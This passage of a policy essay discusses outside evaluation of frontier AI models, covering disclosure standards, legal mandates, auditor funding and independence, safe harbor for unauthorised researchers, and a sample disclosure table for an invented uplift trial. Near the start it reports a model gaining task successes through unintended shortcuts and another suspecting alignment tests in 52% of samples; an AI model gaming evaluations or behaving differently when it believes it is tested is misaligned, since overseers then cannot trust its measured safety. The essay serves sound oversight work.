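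OpenAI's list adds the budget, the number of attempts and the checks for misleading results. Those checks can change a result substantially. In one of OpenAI's examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after staff removed successes that the model had obtained through unintended shortcuts. In another case, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to restrictions on it, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo found signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, so its good behaviour was less reassuring than the scores alone suggested.

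Evaluators can also report findings separately for different versions of a product. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes what the model told biologists without the safeguards in OpenAI's API, then reports a test of the biology safeguards after the model's limited release. This lets readers distinguish results about the model's knowledge from results about what users could obtain.

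Long disclosures can become a formality that nobody reads. They may also reveal test questions, which developers could then include in training data, deliberately or not. A one-page statement at the front and a confidential annex would reduce both problems. But disclosure does not make up for limited access. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra, and readers still do not know what it would have found in twenty.

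A disclosure should also include the conditions under which it expires. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when important assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases or incidents. For a capability test, the conditions could be the same changes that call for a retest. Including them takes evaluators almost no effort and gives readers a reason to stop quoting an old result.

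### Should the law require outside evaluation?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power. He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. AEF-1 can help an evaluator ask for more time or explain that it had too little, but because the standard is voluntary, the evaluator can't use it to force a company to grant more.

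OpenAI now supports some kind of compulsory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Given his role, this is the company's official position. However, such requirements would not have to include outside evaluation, and a company could support them while opposing any particular rule on access or publication.

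The case for keeping evaluation voluntary is that the methods are immature. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told NPR that measurements become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents. A law that prescribed today's tests might force companies to keep running them after they stopped being useful. The world also has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. A sudden legal duty to evaluate models could create demand for poor ones.

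These are good reasons not to write particular benchmarks into law, but weaker reasons to leave publication rights, minimum time and disclosure to negotiation, because those terms would still make sense if the tests changed. A law could set these terms and let a technical body update the methods. It could apply first to a few leading developers while more evaluators gain experience.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Princeton CITP reports that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside experts, raised a concern at a Princeton event that no clear framework shows which evaluators are trustworthy and in which subjects. Accreditation would also address that problem. Governments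 could meanwhile require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would create demand for audits without a general legal duty to have them.

### Who appoints and pays the evaluators?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on one AI company. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. It also cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives push results in management's favour. The comparison is useful, although AI evaluators have less settled standards than accountants, and so have more room to soften a judgement without breaking a rule.

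Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want alternatives to payment by the company under audit. A regulator could, for example, charge every covered developer a fee and assign evaluators from an accredited list. Developers would still pay for the evaluations but could not reward or punish an evaluator for its findings. They could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or poor security, but would not make the final choice.

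Public funding would not remove every tie. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A long waiting period would therefore exclude some of the best evaluators. For now, it may be better to keep evaluators from assessing companies they recently worked for or hold shares in, and to disclose weaker ties.

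Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small developers. A $1.9 million trial like Active Site's would cost about 0.4% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and 19% for one with revenue of $10 million. But exempting every small company would be risky, because a small company can publish the weights of a very capable model. Brundage and colleagues' definition avoids this risk because it is based on performance. It would also cover the developers of leading open-weight models, since UK AISI estimates that these models trail the frontier by less than a year on cyber tasks.

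The duty to evaluate a model could therefore depend on its capability, and the fee on the developer's revenue. Small developers whose models are well behind the frontier could run standard automated tests and have an outsider repeat a sample of them. If a small developer's model came close to a dangerous threshold, it would get the same evaluation as a large company's, and the common fund would pay most of the cost. Large companies may object to subsidising small ones, but they would also benefit, since a disaster caused by a competitor's model could damage the whole industry.

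### Protection for researchers who test without permission

All of these arrangements involve appointed evaluators, but other people test released models without an invitation. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter on their behalf. They asked companies for a "safe harbor" (a promise not to punish good-faith research) and direct channels for reporting problems, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Shayne Longpre and colleagues set out the proposal in an accompanying paper.

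In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney often prohibited research into such weaknesses. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explains that companies could suspend a researcher's account or take legal action, often with no formal way to appeal. The risk of losing an account could by itself seriously deter a researcher who needed it for other work. The letter is not evidence of what each company allows now.

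Better contracts cannot replace this kind of protection, because if only invited evaluators can look for problems, outsiders may never learn about those that the evaluators missed or had no permission to publish. However, an attacker could claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues would limit protection to people who follow established good practice. They also want victims to still have someone to hold responsible.

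A workable rule could protect researchers who use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown that a weakness exists, and report it privately before publishing. It would not entitle them to a model without safeguards. Developers could still suspend an account while they investigated, provided a person reviewed the case quickly and restored access if the research met these conditions. This would take developers some staff time, but little compared with what an embedded evaluation requires.

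### A disclosure statement for an uplift trial

Suppose researchers test whether Elm 2, an invented model, helps beginners insert a gene into a harmless bacterium. They randomly assign 120 people to use Elm 2 and the internet, and 120 to use the internet alone. Twenty-four people with Elm 2 succeed (20%), compared with 18 without it (15%). This trial would not support a newspaper headline saying that AI does not help beginners with laboratory work, and the disclosure statement shows why.

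| Subject | Statement | How it limits the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | We tested whether access to Elm 2 raises beginners' success at one procedure within ten days. | The result does not cover experts, other procedures or a complete route to a weapon. |
| Choice of model | We asked five developers for access and chose the highest-scoring model on a named biology test from the three that agreed. | A model from either developer that refused might help more. One model cannot represent AI in general. |
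| Version | We used the checkpoint of 3 March throughout. The developer trained the model further before its launch in May. | The public version may give more or less help. |
| Host and tools | The developer hosted the model. Participants could use its web search but no specialised biology software. | Better tools might increase the uplift. |
| Safeguards | Classifiers were off. Trained refusals were on, and the model refused 7% of requests. | The trial measures neither the launched product nor the model's full ability. |
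| Access and preparation | We could send requests and read the answers, but not fine-tune the model. We had 15 business days to prepare, having asked for 20. | We may have missed a better way to use it. |
| Users | Participants were undergraduates with two hours of training in using AI. | People with more practice might benefit more. |
| Baseline | The comparison group had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nine people admitted using a chatbot at home. | The measured uplift may be slightly too small. |
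| Result | The difference was 5 percentage points (95% interval: −4.6 to 14.6). | The data fit no effect, a small loss or nearly double the success rate. |
| Money and ties | A foundation paid for the trial. The developer provided free usage, and one researcher used to work there. | Readers may want another team to repeat the trial. |
| Publication | The developer had ten business days to comment and no veto. It removed details of its classifiers. We withheld two hazardous transcripts. | Outsiders cannot check those transcripts or how the classifiers would have changed the result. |
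| Expiry | Review this result if Elm 2 gets laboratory software or a later model scores at least ten points higher on the biology test. | After such a change, the result describes an earlier system. |

The wide interval and the missing developers matter far more than the comparison group's chatbot use. If the nine people who used a chatbot got the full benefit of Elm 2, then 7.5% of the comparison group was in effect treated. Correcting for this by dividing the measured difference by 0.925 raises it from 5 points to about 5.4, which hardly changes the conclusion.

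An accurate headline would be "Trial finds no clear benefit from one AI model for beginners in a gene-transfer task". The first paragraph should add that a gain of up to about 15 percentage points remains possible, and that the researchers tested a pre-launch version of the model.
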